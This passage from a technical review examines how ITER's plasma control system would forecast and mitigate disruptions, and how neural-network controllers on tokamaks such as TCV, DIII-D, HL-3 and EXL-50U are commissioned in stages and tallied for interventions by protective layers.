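A faulty neural network could require any of the three. If a PID loop replaced a network that regulates plasma pressure, one control function would change. Replacing a policy that commands all the coils would change the structure, because several classical loops would have to take over. If those loops could not hold the plasma's shape, the goal would also have to change, either to a shape that is easier to hold or to a ramp-down.

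### Compact controllers and a neural network's replacement

Some control functions conflict because they send commands to the same output. *Architectural concept for the ITER Plasma Control System* (Treutterer, Humphreys and colleagues, 2014) proposes grouping such functions in a "compact controller", where a mode selector activates exactly one at a time. Compact controllers can be nested, so that a high-level controller sets the targets for simpler ones below it. *Design of the ITER Plasma Control System for Disruption Prevention and Mitigation* plans for engineers to take these modules, already validated, from a library.

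The selector works the same way however a function calculates its commands, so engineers could put a neural network and a classical alternative in one compact controller. Only the selected one could send a command, whereas in PACMAN two conflicting requests block each other and the actuator receives neither. A fault in the network could not keep it active as long as the selector relied on other signals.

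For the selector to hand over control smoothly, the inactive classical controller would have to keep tracking the plasma and the coil voltages, as on EXL-50U. A strict one-at-a-time rule excludes the gradual blend that HL-3 uses, unless engineers define the blend as a separate mode.

The two alternatives must also cover the same outputs, so a policy that sets every coil voltage has to be paired with a complete set of classical loops, and the selector has to sit above them all. A retrained network would be a new module and need validating again before it entered the library, which would be slower than PACMAN's weekly updates.

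### Looking for exceptions before they occur

ITER's forecasting system would combine three kinds of calculation. One projects the health of the plant's hardware from its present condition. Another simulates the plasma faster than real time. The third calculates how close the present and simulated plasmas come to the limits of stability and control.

A faster-than-real-time simulation starts from the latest estimate of the plasma's state and predicts how it will change. To look 2 seconds ahead and finish a new forecast every 100 milliseconds, the simulation must run at least 20 times faster than real time. This is more feasible on ITER than on a small machine because the profiles of a large, hot plasma change slowly. Humphreys and colleagues report that RAPTOR, which already ran in real time on TCV and ASDEX Upgrade, could run faster than real time for ITER.

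How far ahead the system has to forecast depends on the response. Humphreys and colleagues estimated that in massive gas injection, the gas takes about 10 milliseconds to reach the plasma and cause a thermal quench. If the plasma first has to be made less elongated or moved to a safer position, the PCS needs several hundred milliseconds. Forecasts of the current profile or a magnetic island may have to reach a few seconds ahead.

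The 2020 slides give vertical control as an example. The key quantity is $\Delta Z_{max}$, the largest displacement from which the coils can still recover the plasma. Humphreys and colleagues propose comparing it with the largest displacement that disturbances are likely to cause:

$$\frac{\Delta Z_{max}}{\Delta Z_{pert}} > C$$

On present machines, $C$ is typically 2 to 3, so if a disturbance could move the plasma by 2 centimetres, the coils should be able to recover it from a displacement of 4 to 6 centimetres.

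A separate control loop would act on this margin continuously, weakly when the plasma is far from the limit and more strongly as it approaches. If the margin still shrank, a state machine would move through a predicted warning, a warning and an alarm. The warning is meant to come more than 2 seconds before the alarm, and the alarm more than 2 seconds before a vertical displacement event (VDE). At the warning stage, the PCS would reduce the elongation even if this spoiled the planned shape. At the alarm stage, it could take over other coils, gyrotrons and beams.

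The forecasting system would mostly assume that the plasma follows its programmed targets, with allowances for simple delays and errors, rather than simulate the PCS's feedback in detail. This assumption is reasonable for a well-understood classical loop, but a neural policy outside its training range might not keep the plasma on target. Running a copy of the network inside the simulation would make the forecast more realistic, and the networks used so far are fast enough to make this practical.

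### What makes a predictor useful

The 2020 slides, which David Humphreys presents partly as his personal views, set out five requirements for a predictor:

1. It predicts a specific problem, such as a VDE or a radiation limit.
2. It gives a continuous measure of how close the problem is, from which the PCS can also generate a trigger.
3. The PCS can calculate it in real time.
4. It is linked to a specific control action and gives enough time to carry it out, so it has to indicate the source of the danger.
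5. It can be extrapolated to ITER before ITER operates, although engineers might improve it later.

These requirements favour predictors of specific events over the general disruption scores that many groups have developed. The disruptivity score that Fu and colleagues used on DIII-D was continuous and ran in real time, but it combined many causes, so it could start a ramp-down but not indicate what to correct. DECAF's VDE forecaster on KSTAR comes closer to meeting the requirements because it predicts one event and its output directly adjusts the elongation. The slides allow one possible exception to the first requirement, a final disruption alarm.

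The fifth requirement is the hardest for predictors that learn from past shots, because a new machine has none. Pautasso, de Vries and colleagues add in *The ITER disruption mitigation trigger* that such predictors are unreliable outside the conditions they learned from and become outdated as operation changes.

### The mitigation chain

Pautasso and colleagues describe how ITER could trigger disruption mitigation. Their concept dates from the preliminary design of 2014 to 2016 and was not yet part of ITER's official technical plan. The chain has five steps:

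1. **Prediction or detection.** The PCS looks for a disruption that it can no longer avoid, or one that has already begun. It also looks for plant faults that could cause one.
2. **Need for mitigation.** The PCS estimates whether the heat and forces would exceed what the machine can tolerate. If they would not, it lets the plasma disrupt without mitigation and shuts down the plant systems.
3. **Injection scheme.** Throughout the shot, the PCS calculates which injectors should fire and when, based on the plasma's state and the injectors that are ready. It regularly sends the latest scheme to the central interlock system (CIS).
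4. **Decision.** The PCS sends the CIS a decision to mitigate. The CIS can also decide by itself after a fatal plant fault or a loss of current control.
5. **Firing.** The CIS triggers each injector according to the scheme, and the mitigation system injects the material.

If the PCS fails, the CIS takes over the decision and uses a valid scheme it has already received. If too few injectors are ready, or the PCS loses contact with the mitigation system, the PCS starts a slow ramp-down while the plasma is still under control.

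Heat loads in the thermal quench require mitigation when the plasma's stored energy exceeds about 25 megajoules. Heat loads in the current quench become critical above a plasma current of about 5 million amperes, and avoiding large forces requires highly reliable mitigation above about 8 million. Runaway electrons, which the electric field of a disruption accelerates to very high energies, could melt parts of the wall at any current.

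Pautasso and colleagues put the delay between the trigger and its effect at 20 to 30 milliseconds, longer than the earlier estimate for gas alone. Runaway electrons may develop in about the same time, so waiting to detect them could be too late, and the scheme may have to include injections against them in advance.

The 2020 slides illustrate this with a sequence that takes less than 30 milliseconds. The initial scheme would fire five injectors against the heat load immediately and five against runaway electrons 20 milliseconds later. When the forecast predicts a VDE, the software switches to a scheme that fires three injectors against the heat load and five against runaway electrons 15 milliseconds later. The plasma then loses vertical control, and the CIS receives the trigger request. Two of the five runaway injectors fail, the mitigation system reports this, and two replacements fire at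 18 milliseconds.

Pautasso and colleagues call the trigger reliable if it starts mitigation for every plasma that needs it, and for no others. A plasma needs mitigation if the PCS can't control it and its disruption would exceed the allowed loads. The trigger has to become more reliable as the current, magnetic field and stored energy rise.

Successful mitigation depends on valid measurements and working injectors as well as a good predictor. Suppose the predictor warns of 98 per cent of disruptions in time, its measurements are valid in 99 per cent of cases, and the injectors work in 99 per cent. If these failures are independent, mitigation works in about 96 per cent of cases. That is near the bottom of the 95 to 99 per cent range that Strait and colleagues give for ITER, even though each part performs well.

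The decision to trigger may move from the PCS to the interlocks. The 2020 slides describe the division of responsibilities as "in flux", and their summary lists triggering as only "maybe" a PCS function. In their worked example, an Advanced Protection System sends the trigger request to the CIS. Karkinsky and colleagues place this system among the interlocks, where it carries out plasma-related protection functions. Moving the decision there would make it less dependent on a PCS that contained a neural network, provided the interlock had its own measurements and predictor.

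### Testing responses in simulation

ITER's engineers test these responses on the Plasma Control System Simulation Platform (PCSSP). According to *A simulation environment for ITER PCS development*, an international team designed it for this purpose because some kinds of control on ITER need to perform ten times better than on existing machines.

The platform connects a simulated PCS to a simulated tokamak, which has separate modules for the diagnostics, the plasma, the actuators and the CIS. In each cycle, the simulated diagnostics send measurements to the PCS, whose commands change the simulated plasma. An event generator and an event injector add faults such as a failed power supply or a growing instability during the run. The design also lets engineers connect the actual PCS hardware to test the software that will run on ITER.

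Engineers will first test each algorithm in simulation against noise, disturbances and a standard set of faults. Later, they will simulate every planned shot before running it, to confirm that it stays within the machine's limits and that the PCS responds properly to likely exceptions. Humphreys and colleagues describe this routine pre-shot check as a highly unusual feature of ITER's operation.

The same platform could test a neural controller and its fallback together. For example, an engineer could freeze a sensor at different points in a shot and measure how long the mode selector takes to activate the classical controller and how far the plasma moves in that time. If the network was trained in the same simulator, a second, independently developed plasma model would make the test more informative.

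*Strategy to systematically design and deploy the ITER plasma control system* (De Vries, Cinque and colleagues, 2024) links each simulation test to the requirement and assumptions behind it. If an assumption changes, such as a coil's response time, engineers can trace which functions they need to recheck. The aim is to avoid disruptions and avoid losing machine time to debugging.

### The design after the revised schedule

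Snipes, De Vries and colleagues report in *ITER plasma control system final design and preparation for first plasma* that the final design of the PCS for ITER's original first operating phase was already complete. That phase needed little exception handling. The 2020 slides show plasmas that carry at most 1 million amperes and last no more than a few seconds.

ITER replaced this plan in 2024. Substantial plasma research is now due to start in 2034 and full operation in 2039, according to Nuclear Engineering International. ITER says the first research phase will now include pulses of up to 15 million amperes. *Fueling modeling and control for ITER start of research operation* (Weldon, 2026) gives a target of about 7.5 million amperes for more than 100 seconds. Both figures exceed the 5 million amperes at which Pautasso and colleagues expect heat loads in the current quench to become critical.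 Forecasting and mitigation will therefore matter from the first phase, when ITER has the least data of its own.

The revised plan also doubles the microwave heating for the first phase from 20 to 40 megawatts, and later raises it to 67. *Progress in the ITER Plasma Control System design* (Vu, De Vries and colleagues, 2026) uses this heating system as an example of how the PCS will combine actuator management with exception handling. It reports that work on the main magnetic, fuelling and heating functions, and on an initial form of disruption avoidance, is well under way. Engineers are specifying these functions in a database and building them in PCSSP.

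The ITER PCS has also controlled real plasmas. *On KSTAR, ITER's plasma control system successfully takes charge* (ITER, 2026) reports a 38-pulse campaign on KSTAR in March 2026. The plasma current exceeded 200,000 amperes, twice the target, and some plasmas lasted more than a second. The campaign tested the system's basic structure, timing and connection to a working machine, and later campaigns will add more control functions. These short, low-current plasmas provide little evidence about how the PCS would handle exceptions at high current.

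Disruption detection and mitigation still need research. *Required R&D in existing fusion facilities to support the new baseline* (Loarte, de Vries and colleagues, 2025) calls for detection methods that work across different tokamaks, and for experiments that show them in routine use. The preferred goal is to detect a disruption early enough to mitigate the thermal quench. If that is impossible, detection should at least make it possible to mitigate the current quench and prevent runaway electrons. The paper gives higher priority to open questions about the mitigation system, including the best size, composition and timing of its shattered pellets.

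### Whether ITER plans to use learned controllers

No public ITER design document appears to call for a neural network to control the plasma, but the documents do mention learned components for forecasting. Humphreys and colleagues list neural networks as one way to predict how the plasma will evolve, and the 2020 design includes "physics or data-driven predictors" to help predict exceptions.

Humphreys and colleagues require every control algorithm to be based on a model of how the plasma and machine respond. They prefer physical models to "black-box" models fitted only to experimental data, because ITER will have limited time to collect the data and test the controllers. But they suggest that a black-box model could be fitted to a physics-based simulation instead, which would not require experiments. Reinforcement learning in a simulator, as was done for TCV, has the same advantage.

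A policy trained in this way still might not serve the requirement's purpose. Humphreys and colleagues want models that let engineers design controllers with guaranteed, measurable performance under defined conditions. Degrave and colleagues left that kind of performance analysis of their TCV policy to future work. Until engineers can provide it, a learned predictor fits ITER's published design more easily than a learned controller.

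## Commissioning a learned controller in stages

ITER's engineers plan to test each control function in simulation first. A simulated plasma behaves only as its model predicts, so a neural network meant to control a real plasma needs further tests. The table gives a possible sequence for them. The numbers in the pass criteria are examples that each team would adjust for its own machine.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Pass criterion |
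|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with varied physics | Instability and poor tracking in the modelled conditions | Errors in the simulator | No loss of control in 1,000 varied runs |
| Replay of old shots | Extreme commands, sensitivity to real noise | How the plasma would respond | Every command is finite and within limits |
| PCS tests with injected signals | Conversion errors, wrong signs, slow code, failed fallback | Behaviour with a live plasma | Output matches the original network, and every injected fault triggers the planned response |
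| Shadow mode | Live timing, present sensor faults and calibrations | Closed-loop stability | No missed cycle in 100 shots |
| Control late in a shot | Closed-loop behaviour in one type of plasma | Slow drifts, other phases of the shot | Position, shape and wall gaps stay within set margins in five shots |
| Limited authority | Longer operation, interaction with other controllers | Stability without the other controllers | Commands reach their limits in less than 1% of cycles |
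| Full authority | Performance in regular use | Rare failures, until there are many shots | Errors and disruptions no worse than with the classical controller in comparable shots |

### Simulating vertical control on EXL-50U

Simulation is the only stage before a real closed-loop shot in which the network's commands change the plasma, so it is the stage for varying growth rates, delays, sensor errors and available actuators to look for combinations that make the network lose control.

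The simulator needs checking first. Xing and colleagues compared theirs with two EXL-50U shots under PID control. In one shot, the plasma only oscillated, but the basic simulation tended towards large excursions or a loss of control. Multiplying the simulated position signal by 2.3 and adding noise made the simulation agree with the shot. The other shot required a factor of 2.6. Since the factor differs between shots, controllers should be tested over a range of factors.

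The team then compared a PID loop, an RL policy and a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller whose gains minimise a weighted sum of position error and control effort in a simplified model. They designed the LQR and trained the policy on one shot, and tested all the controllers on a plasma reconstructed from another. The target rose by 50 millimetres, stayed there and returned to the midplane within 250 milliseconds. The error score in the table is

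$$\int_0^T t\,|e(t)|\,dt$$

where $e$ is the position error, so errors late in the run count more than early ones.

| Controller | Error score ($10^{-5}$ m·s²) | Largest error | Typical coil voltage (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.67 | 37.9 mm | 35.7 V |
| LQR | 96.07 | 51.2 mm | 37.7 V |
| LQR with integral term | 9.20 | 37.9 mm | 36.8 V |
| RL | 14.14 | 36.8 mm | 24.4 V |
| RL with integral term | 3.06 | 36.8 mm | 30.3 V |

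The plain RL policy used about a third less voltage than PID but had twice the error score. With an integral term, the policy had less than half of PID's error score and still used 15 per cent less voltage. However, the simulated PID loop's integral gain was 12.5 times lower than the one the team lists for EXL-50U's operational loop, so the comparison does not show that RL would beat the operational loop.

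### A rotation controller that did better in simulation

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that passed its simulated tests but did less well on DIII-D. The controller sets beam power, beam torque, gas and microwave heating to control how fast the plasma rotates at each distance from its centre. The team trained it in a model fitted to about 18,000 past shots.

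In simulation, the rotation followed its targets closely. In DIII-D shot 203022, the controller responded sensibly to each new target, but a steady error remained. The team attributes the difference mainly to the inputs. The policy received smooth profiles in simulation, like those reconstructed after a shot, but in the experiment it received noisier real-time estimates from the neural network RTCAKENN. The model also omitted actuator delays, and the gyrotrons and neutral beams had problems during the session.

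The team had added random noise to the policy's inputs during training, but real measurement errors can have a different pattern. Replaying recorded RTCAKENN profiles through the policy would have shown how strongly such errors changed its commands, but not how large the steady error would be, because that also depends on the plasma's response.

At about 5.2 seconds into the shot, the rotation moved back towards its target without any contribution from the controller, so a small error is not enough to credit the controller. A comparison shot with fixed actuators would help separate such changes from the controller's effect.

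### Offline benchmarks

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data, without trying actions on the machine. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (Bao, Sonker and colleagues, 2026) introduces RL4F, a benchmark for comparing such methods. Its four tasks are to control the profiles of rotation, density, temperature and pressure. According to 新浪科技's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器？* (2026), a later version adds the safety factor and normalised beta.

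RL4F fits 25 neural networks to historical DIII-D shots and uses them together as a substitute for the tokamak. The benchmark replays the recorded actuator commands through this model to generate one set of training data for all methods. It then tests every trained policy on the same model, using the same 300 shots held back from training.

The best method depends on the task. RAMBO had the lowest rotation error, but its temperature error was 3.4 times that of the best method. Rankings can also change between test setups. In RL4F's rotation task, MOPO had an error of 8.7 and MOBILE had 26.9, the worst of the 12 methods. In the earlier rotation study by Sonker and colleagues, MOPO had an error of 84.6 and MOBILE had 33.0. The two studies used different training data and test shots, so the absolute errors are not comparable, but the reversed ranking is a reason not to choose a controller from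 one benchmark score.

A policy that scores well on the RL4F benchmark still has much of the commissioning sequence to go through untested. The training data and the test come from the same model, so a policy can score well by exploiting differences between the model and the real plasma. The benchmark covers only the flat-top on one machine, in 20-millisecond steps, which are far too long for vertical control. It scores tracking error, so it does not test the response to a failed sensor or a tripped gyrotron, or the handover to a classical controller.

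Bao and colleagues write that DIII-D experiments have verified the effectiveness of policies trained on the same set of models. The published experiment they cite is the rotation study, whose one reported shot had a persistent error. The study is evidence that such a policy can run and respond sensibly, but it does not show that benchmark scores predict performance on the machine.

### Replay and tests inside the PCS

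In a replay, the network receives measurements from an old shot and the team examines the commands it would have sent. The replayed shots should include some with failed sensors, disruptions and unusual plasmas as well as good ones. The team can see whether the commands jump, stay at their limits or become invalid, and whether the input checks would have stopped the network in time.

The next tests use the version of the network that will run in the plasma control system (PCS). On DIII-D, Keras2c converts many networks from the Python code used in training to C. It also automatically checks that the converted code is correct, according to *Implementation of AI/Deep Learning Disruption Predictor into a Plasma Control System* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2022). The converted network must also fit on the control computer. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* gives a limit of about 3 megabytes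 for each converted file and warns that running many of these networks together uses a lot of memory.

Engineers can then inject artificial signals, as ITER's event generator will do in simulation. For example, they could feed in a 1-centimetre upward displacement and check that the coil command would push the plasma down. They could also delay the network's output or replace it with an invalid number, and measure how long the fallback takes to start. PACMAN's edge-burst predictor already has a test input that allows this kind of test.

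These tests should run at the real control rate. Subbotin and colleagues trained their DIII-D magnetic policies with one action per millisecond, but the PCS ran them every 0.25 milliseconds. The policies still worked, but a team should test such a difference before connecting the coils.

### Why replay and shadow mode cannot test stability

In shadow mode, the network runs during a live shot and the PCS records its commands without sending them to any actuator. As in a replay, another controller controls the plasma. If the network commands too little correction, the plasma does not drift as a result, so shadow mode does not test how the network would respond to that drift.

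A simple model of vertical control shows how much this can hide:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \gamma\,z(t) - \gamma k\,z(t-\tau)$$

Here $z$ is the vertical displacement, $\gamma$ the growth rate, $k$ the strength of the correction and $\tau$ the delay. Without a delay, the plasma is stable only if $k$ is greater than 1. Suppose a working controller has $k = 1.1$ and the network has $k = 0.9$. If the plasma never moves more than 2 millimetres in the recording, their corrections differ by at most the equivalent of 0.4 millimetres of displacement. This difference is small, but the network's correction is too weak to stabilise the plasma. If the network were in control and the growth rate were 150 per second, a 1-millimetre displacement would reach 3 centimetres in about a quarter of a second.

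Delay can cause the opposite problem, where a strong correction arrives too late and makes the plasma oscillate. With $k = 2$, the model becomes unstable when the delay exceeds about $0.6/\gamma$. This limit is 4 milliseconds at a growth rate $\gamma$ of 150 per second, and 0.4 milliseconds at 1,400 per second. In a recording of a quiet plasma, a network that reacts 5 milliseconds late may look almost identical to one that reacts on time.

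A good policy may send very different commands from the classical controller, because different combinations of coil voltages can produce the same plasma shape. A pass criterion based on matching the classical controller could therefore reject a good network, and it could also accept an unstable one. Shadow mode is better suited to counting missed cycles, invalid inputs and commands outside the limits.

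### Documented shadow-mode runs

Disruption predictors are easier to test in shadow mode because their forecasts can be compared with what happened to the plasma. The DPRF predictor, for example, ran on EAST without being used for control.

Tang and colleagues describe a similar case on DIII-D. Their deep-learning predictor, FRNN, ran inside the PCS for what they call a significant number of shots over a year. Each prediction consistently took around 1 millisecond to compute. The PCS saved the predictions and made them available to other algorithms in real time. Tang and colleagues report no actuator that responded to the predictions, but they do not state that the output was disconnected, so this may not strictly have been shadow mode.

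The timing result would not apply to a coil controller. A millisecond is fast enough for many disruption warnings, but it is four times as long as DIII-D's shape-control cycle. Running 100 five-second shots in shadow mode at 4 kilohertz would test about 2 million cycles, enough to find occasional delays that a short bench test could miss.

Published examples of shadow-mode runs with learned controllers are harder to find. Subbotin et al., Xing et al. and Sonker et al. all report simulations followed by closed-loop shots, but no shadow-mode run in between. The teams may have done one without reporting it.

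### Magnetic control at the end of DIII-D shots

The first real test of stability comes when the network controls the plasma. On DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues used a module that could override the standard shape controller mid-shot to test their policies at the end of other research programmes' shots. By then the other researchers had most of their data, so they would lose little if a policy failed. A failure could still damage the machine or delay the next shot, so a late test on ITER would also need to start at low plasma current.

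Using other programmes' shots also limits which policies can run. DIII-D's patch panel determines which coils are active and which way their currents flow, and each policy works with only one panel setting. The team trained four policies and tested them with three settings. Commissioning such a policy therefore requires a simple check of the panel setting before every shot.

The first test, shot 201381, kept the standard 20-kilohertz vertical loop running to help hold the plasma's position. In shot 201382, the team extended the policy's control from 0.5 to 3 seconds, which was demanding because no training run had lasted longer than 1 second. They switched off the vertical loop at 3 seconds, and control quality did not change noticeably before the shot ended.

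Switching off the vertical loop tested whether the policy could stabilise the plasma by itself. The earlier operation could not test this because the PCS adds the loop's commands to those of the policy, so the loop can stabilise a plasma that the policy would lose. In the simple model above, a classical loop with $k = 1.5$ and a network with $k = 0.5$ have a stable total of 2, but the network alone would fail. The result in shot 201382 is good evidence that the policy could stabilise that plasma alone. It does not show how much margin the policy had, since Subbotin and colleagues do not report the vertical growth rate.

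In the same shot, under higher plasma pressure than in the reference case, the outer boundary moved closer to the wall even though the plasma's centre stayed on target. A test of vertical stability would miss this problem. The paper's abstract states that the controllers reached their targets from the first shot without further tuning, which is fair for the plasma's centre but overstates the control of the boundary. A pass criterion for this stage should include the smallest gap between the plasma and the wall.

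### What the retrained controllers improved

The 2024 policies were trained on simulated plasmas whose pressure fell during each run. For the 2025 policies, the team used measured temperature and density profiles, scaled them by a different factor in each run, and held them constant during the run, so training included sustained high pressure.

In the second test session, the overall errors stayed within 1.5 centimetres for the plasma's shape and 1 centimetre for its centre. Neither changes in beam power nor fuel pellet injections visibly affected the centre or the X-point. The 2025 policies performed equally well at all the pressures tested, whereas errors under the 2024 policies had grown with pressure.

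The new treatment of pressure probably explains much of the improvement, but the 2025 policies also trained on more data, with 2,230 plasma states from 14 shots compared with 119 states from 5 shots for the policy in shot 201382. They also used a different reference shot and fewer sensors. Training another policy on the larger dataset with the old pressure treatment would show how much each change contributed.

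The X-point remained harder to control. Across 11 shots, its horizontal error was about 0.4 centimetres, but its vertical error was about 4 centimetres. The team expected this because the training did not control how current was distributed near the plasma's edge. To exclude transients, the team measured these errors over only the last 100 milliseconds of each controlled period. The figures describe steady accuracy well, but a commissioning test also needs to measure the largest error after each handover.

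### Vertical control in seven EXL-50U shots

Xing and colleagues report more than ten real shots in which their RL policy kept the plasma stable during its preset time window. In seven of these shots, they compared the policy with the operational PID loop, evaluating PID from 450 to 550 milliseconds and the policy from 550 to 650 milliseconds. The average position errors were similar, at 1 to 5 millimetres in most shots, and the policy used less coil voltage in all seven.

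Comparing the two controllers within one shot removes many differences between plasmas. However, PID always came first, so any steady change in the plasma over those 200 milliseconds would affect the comparison. Reversing the order in half of the shots would address this. The team calls the seven shots representative but does not explain how it chose them. Reporting every takeover would strengthen the result.

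The scored windows also exclude the policy's weakest period. In shot 20177, the policy stayed in control until 750 milliseconds, but the plasma current began to fall at about 650. The plasma then drifted from the midplane and its oscillations grew. The policy had passed a flat-top test but was poorly prepared for the ramp-down. A team that tests a controller late in a shot should either return control before the ramp-down or include the ramp-down in training.

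### From limited to full authority

A team can give a network more authority by widening its command range, permitting faster changes, adding coils or leaving it in control for longer. Making one of these changes at a time makes a failure easier to explain. The team should also record how often the limits change a command. If a network constantly commands 12 megawatts and a clamp limits the power to 10, the plasma may stay on target because 10 megawatts happens to be the right amount. Raising the clamp would then remove the limit that had kept the plasma stable.

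At full authority, the main difficulty is running enough shots to establish a low failure rate. Eleven takeovers without a failure would still be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 24 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 comparable failure-free shots. A team on a research machine can collect these during ordinary operation, provided it keeps the network unchanged and counts every attempt.

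Retraining complicates the count because a new version may fail where the old one succeeded. The team can repeat the simulations, replays and PCS tests automatically for every version. It should also repeat at least a short late-shot test, even after a small change, because the automated tests cannot show how the real plasma will respond to the new network.

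## How often the protective layers stepped in during published shots

In about 50 published shots, a neural network controlled part of a tokamak plasma. The papers describe two clear, unplanned interventions by a layer outside the network. On TCV, the disruption interlock wrongly detected a disruption during a fast ramp-down and disabled hardware. On DIII-D, a minimum beam power stopped a policy from reducing the heating further. At least four of these shots disrupted, including the two with interventions. The true number of interventions is probably higher, because several papers do not report how often a limit changed a command or a check blocked one.

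### What to count

An intervention is any case in which a layer outside the learned controller changed, refused or replaced its command, or ended the shot. Interventions vary greatly in seriousness, so each kind needs its own count. Disruptions belong in the same table, although they are not interventions, because interventions are meant to prevent them.

| Event | When to count it |
|---|---|
| Command limited | A clamp or rate limit changes the network's command |
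| Output refused | A check blocks the command or stops the network from running |
| Return to classical control | A fault or alarm, and not the schedule, removes the network |
| Early ramp-down | An alarm starts the ramp-down before the planned time |
| Mitigation | The mitigation system injects gas or pellets |
| Interlock trip | A protection outside the PCS disables equipment or ends the plasma |
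| Operator abort | A person ends the shot or switches the network off |
| Disruption | The plasma disrupts under the network, or within a stated time after the network gives up control |

The count excludes planned handovers and planned endings. On EXL-50U, for example, the ordinary plasma control system (PCS) takes over again when the network's preset window ends, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

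Taken literally, the definition would also include normal operation. Wang and colleagues explain that in the 2026 TCV design, the PCS routinely adds a correction to the network's coil-current targets to cancel stray magnetic fields from the ohmic coils. On DIII-D, the PCS adds the fast vertical loop's commands to those of the policy. A 3-second window at 4 kilohertz contains 12,000 control cycles, so a shot with no faults could have 12,000 "interventions" under this definition. A useful count includes only the changes that a limit, fault or alarm triggers.

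Some limits never trigger because the network's output range already keeps commands within them. The EXL-50U policy produces a number between −1 and 1, which software converts to a voltage between −180 and 180 volts. Xing and colleagues set the supply limit in their simulations at 190 volts, so a clamp at that level would never act. The DIII-D magnetic policies have a similar fixed range. Time spent at the end of the range should be recorded separately from interventions, because it shows that the controller has no capacity left.

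Hardware can also fail to follow a command without any protection acting. Degrave and colleagues report that a TCV power supply can get stuck when a coil current changes direction, delivering no current for an extended period if the requested voltage is too low. They trained a policy to avoid this by requesting more voltage at that point. A stuck supply would show up in a comparison of requested and delivered output, but not in a log of clamps.

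In these papers, "termination" usually means the end of a simulated training run rather than the loss of a real plasma. Subbotin and colleagues, for instance, ended a simulated run when the plasma's shape parameters were more than 16 centimetres from their targets, but did not apply this rule during real shots.

### The published experiments

The table covers experiments in which a network sent commands or targets during the shot. It excludes networks that only made predictions. It also excludes the KSTAR work of 2021 and 2022 and the TCV ramp-down trajectories, because those networks ran before the shot and sent no live commands that another layer could override.

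| Experiment | Shots attempted | Shots reported | Action by an outside layer | Plasmas lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV, 2022, all coils | No total in main text or methods | At least 7 | No count in main text or methods | No count in main text or methods |
| TCV, 2023, all coils | Not reported | 4 | Not reported | 1 (shot 77505) |
| TCV, 2026, coil-current targets | At least 4 | 4 | 1 false interlock trip, after a deliberate test of early ramp-down | 1 (shot 87970) |
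| DIII-D, 2024, tearing-mode avoidance | At least 4 | 4 | Minimum beam power limited the policy in shot 193277 | 2 (shots 193277 and 193282) |
| DIII-D, 2025, magnetic control | Not reported | At least 14 | Not reported | Not reported |
| DIII-D, PACMAN heating control | Not reported | 1 (shot 204975) | Not reported | Not reported |
| HL-3, first campaign | 8 | 3 usable | Planned return to PID | Disruptions often followed the return |
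| HL-3, second campaign | 5 | 3 under the policy | Planned return to PID | None of the 3 |
| EXL-50U, 2026 | More than 10 | 7 compared with PID | Planned return to the ordinary PCS | No loss of vertical control within the windows |

Some of these totals are minimums. The seven TCV shots from 2022 are six demonstrations plus a repeat of one without heating. The 14 DIII-D magnetic-control shots are three named shots from the first session plus the 11 from the second that Subbotin and colleagues used for their error statistics.

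Subbotin and colleagues give no count of clamped commands, refused outputs or returns to the standard controller, but they also do not state that there were none. Their policies could reach the ends of the command range many times without visibly affecting the published plasma shapes. In 3 seconds, a policy runs 12,000 cycles and sends 216,000 commands to the 18 coils. If 0.1 per cent of those commands hit a limit, there would be 216 limited commands in a shot that looked smooth.

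*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* also gives no count of interventions, although it describes the checks in detail. Teams had run nine experiments on the framework by the time of the paper, which describes five of them. The software reports command conflicts and input errors to the operators, so the shot records may already contain much of the information needed for a count.

The rotation controller on DIII-D is not in the table because its one published shot, 203022, is hard to classify. Hardware faults occurred during that session, but they would count as interventions only if another layer changed the network's command in response.

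### What the individual cases show

A low number of interventions can mean that the protection was missing. TCV shot 77505 disrupted with no recorded intervention, but Tracey and colleagues describe no automatic fallback. One that acted in time would have added an intervention to the table and might have prevented the disruption. The number of interventions therefore means little unless the paper also lists which layers were active and what would have triggered them.

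Shot 87970 shows how a count can instead overstate the number of problems. Its early ramp-down, interlock trip and disruption could look like three separate problems, although the team had planned the ramp-down and the false interlock trip caused the disruption. Papers should therefore give the number of affected shots and the order of events in each one, as well as totals.

The team blamed the loss of the plasma in DIII-D shot 193277 on the minimum beam power, a simple command limit and normally the mildest kind of intervention. A count of limited commands should also report how long each limit acted and how much the command the actuator received differed from the network's request. Otherwise, a clamp that acts for a few milliseconds counts the same as a minimum that holds for the rest of a shot.

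The team considered the loss of current control in shot 193282 unrelated to the policy. That may be right, but the shot still belongs in the list with its suspected cause. If researchers leave out such failures, readers cannot check the attribution or see whether the same fault keeps occurring under learned control.

In the first HL-3 campaign, disruptions often came after PID control had resumed. A strict count would assign them to the PID controller, although the team linked them to the switch. The count should therefore include a period after each handover, long enough to cover the blend and let the coil currents settle, and the team should choose its length before the experiment.

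### Why the shots do not give a rate

The four known disruptions in about 50 shots (8 per cent) cannot be used to estimate the risk of using a learned controller, because the papers chose their shots for different purposes and most do not say how many others there were. HL-3's two campaigns, for example, had 13 shots, of which six gave usable results under the policy. If the team had published only those six, readers would not know about the other seven. Some of those seven may have failed for reasons unrelated to the network, but readers need the full list of shots to find out.

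The result also depends on when the count starts. The DIII-D tearing-mode results leave out shots in which a mode appeared before the policy took over. This is reasonable for judging how the policy acts once it has control, but measuring how often a planned use of the policy succeeds would require including those shots.

Combining experiments also mixes different controllers. Tracey and colleagues report four shots with four separately trained policies. The seven TCV shots of 2022 tested six policies, with only the heated plasma and its unheated repeat sharing one. These shots give some information about the training method but very little about how often any one policy fails. The HL-3 shots are better for estimating that because both campaigns used the same policy, though the vertical control system around it changed.

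Accuracy figures do not show how often control fails, because teams often calculate them only for the successful part of a shot. In shot 77505, the average X-point error was 1.74 centimetres, less than half that of an earlier snowflake shot. Tracey and colleagues measured it only while the plasma was under control, so the disruption does not affect it. Subbotin and colleagues used only the last 100 milliseconds of each controlled period, a total of 1.1 seconds of plasma from 11 shots. Both choices are sensible for measuring accuracy.

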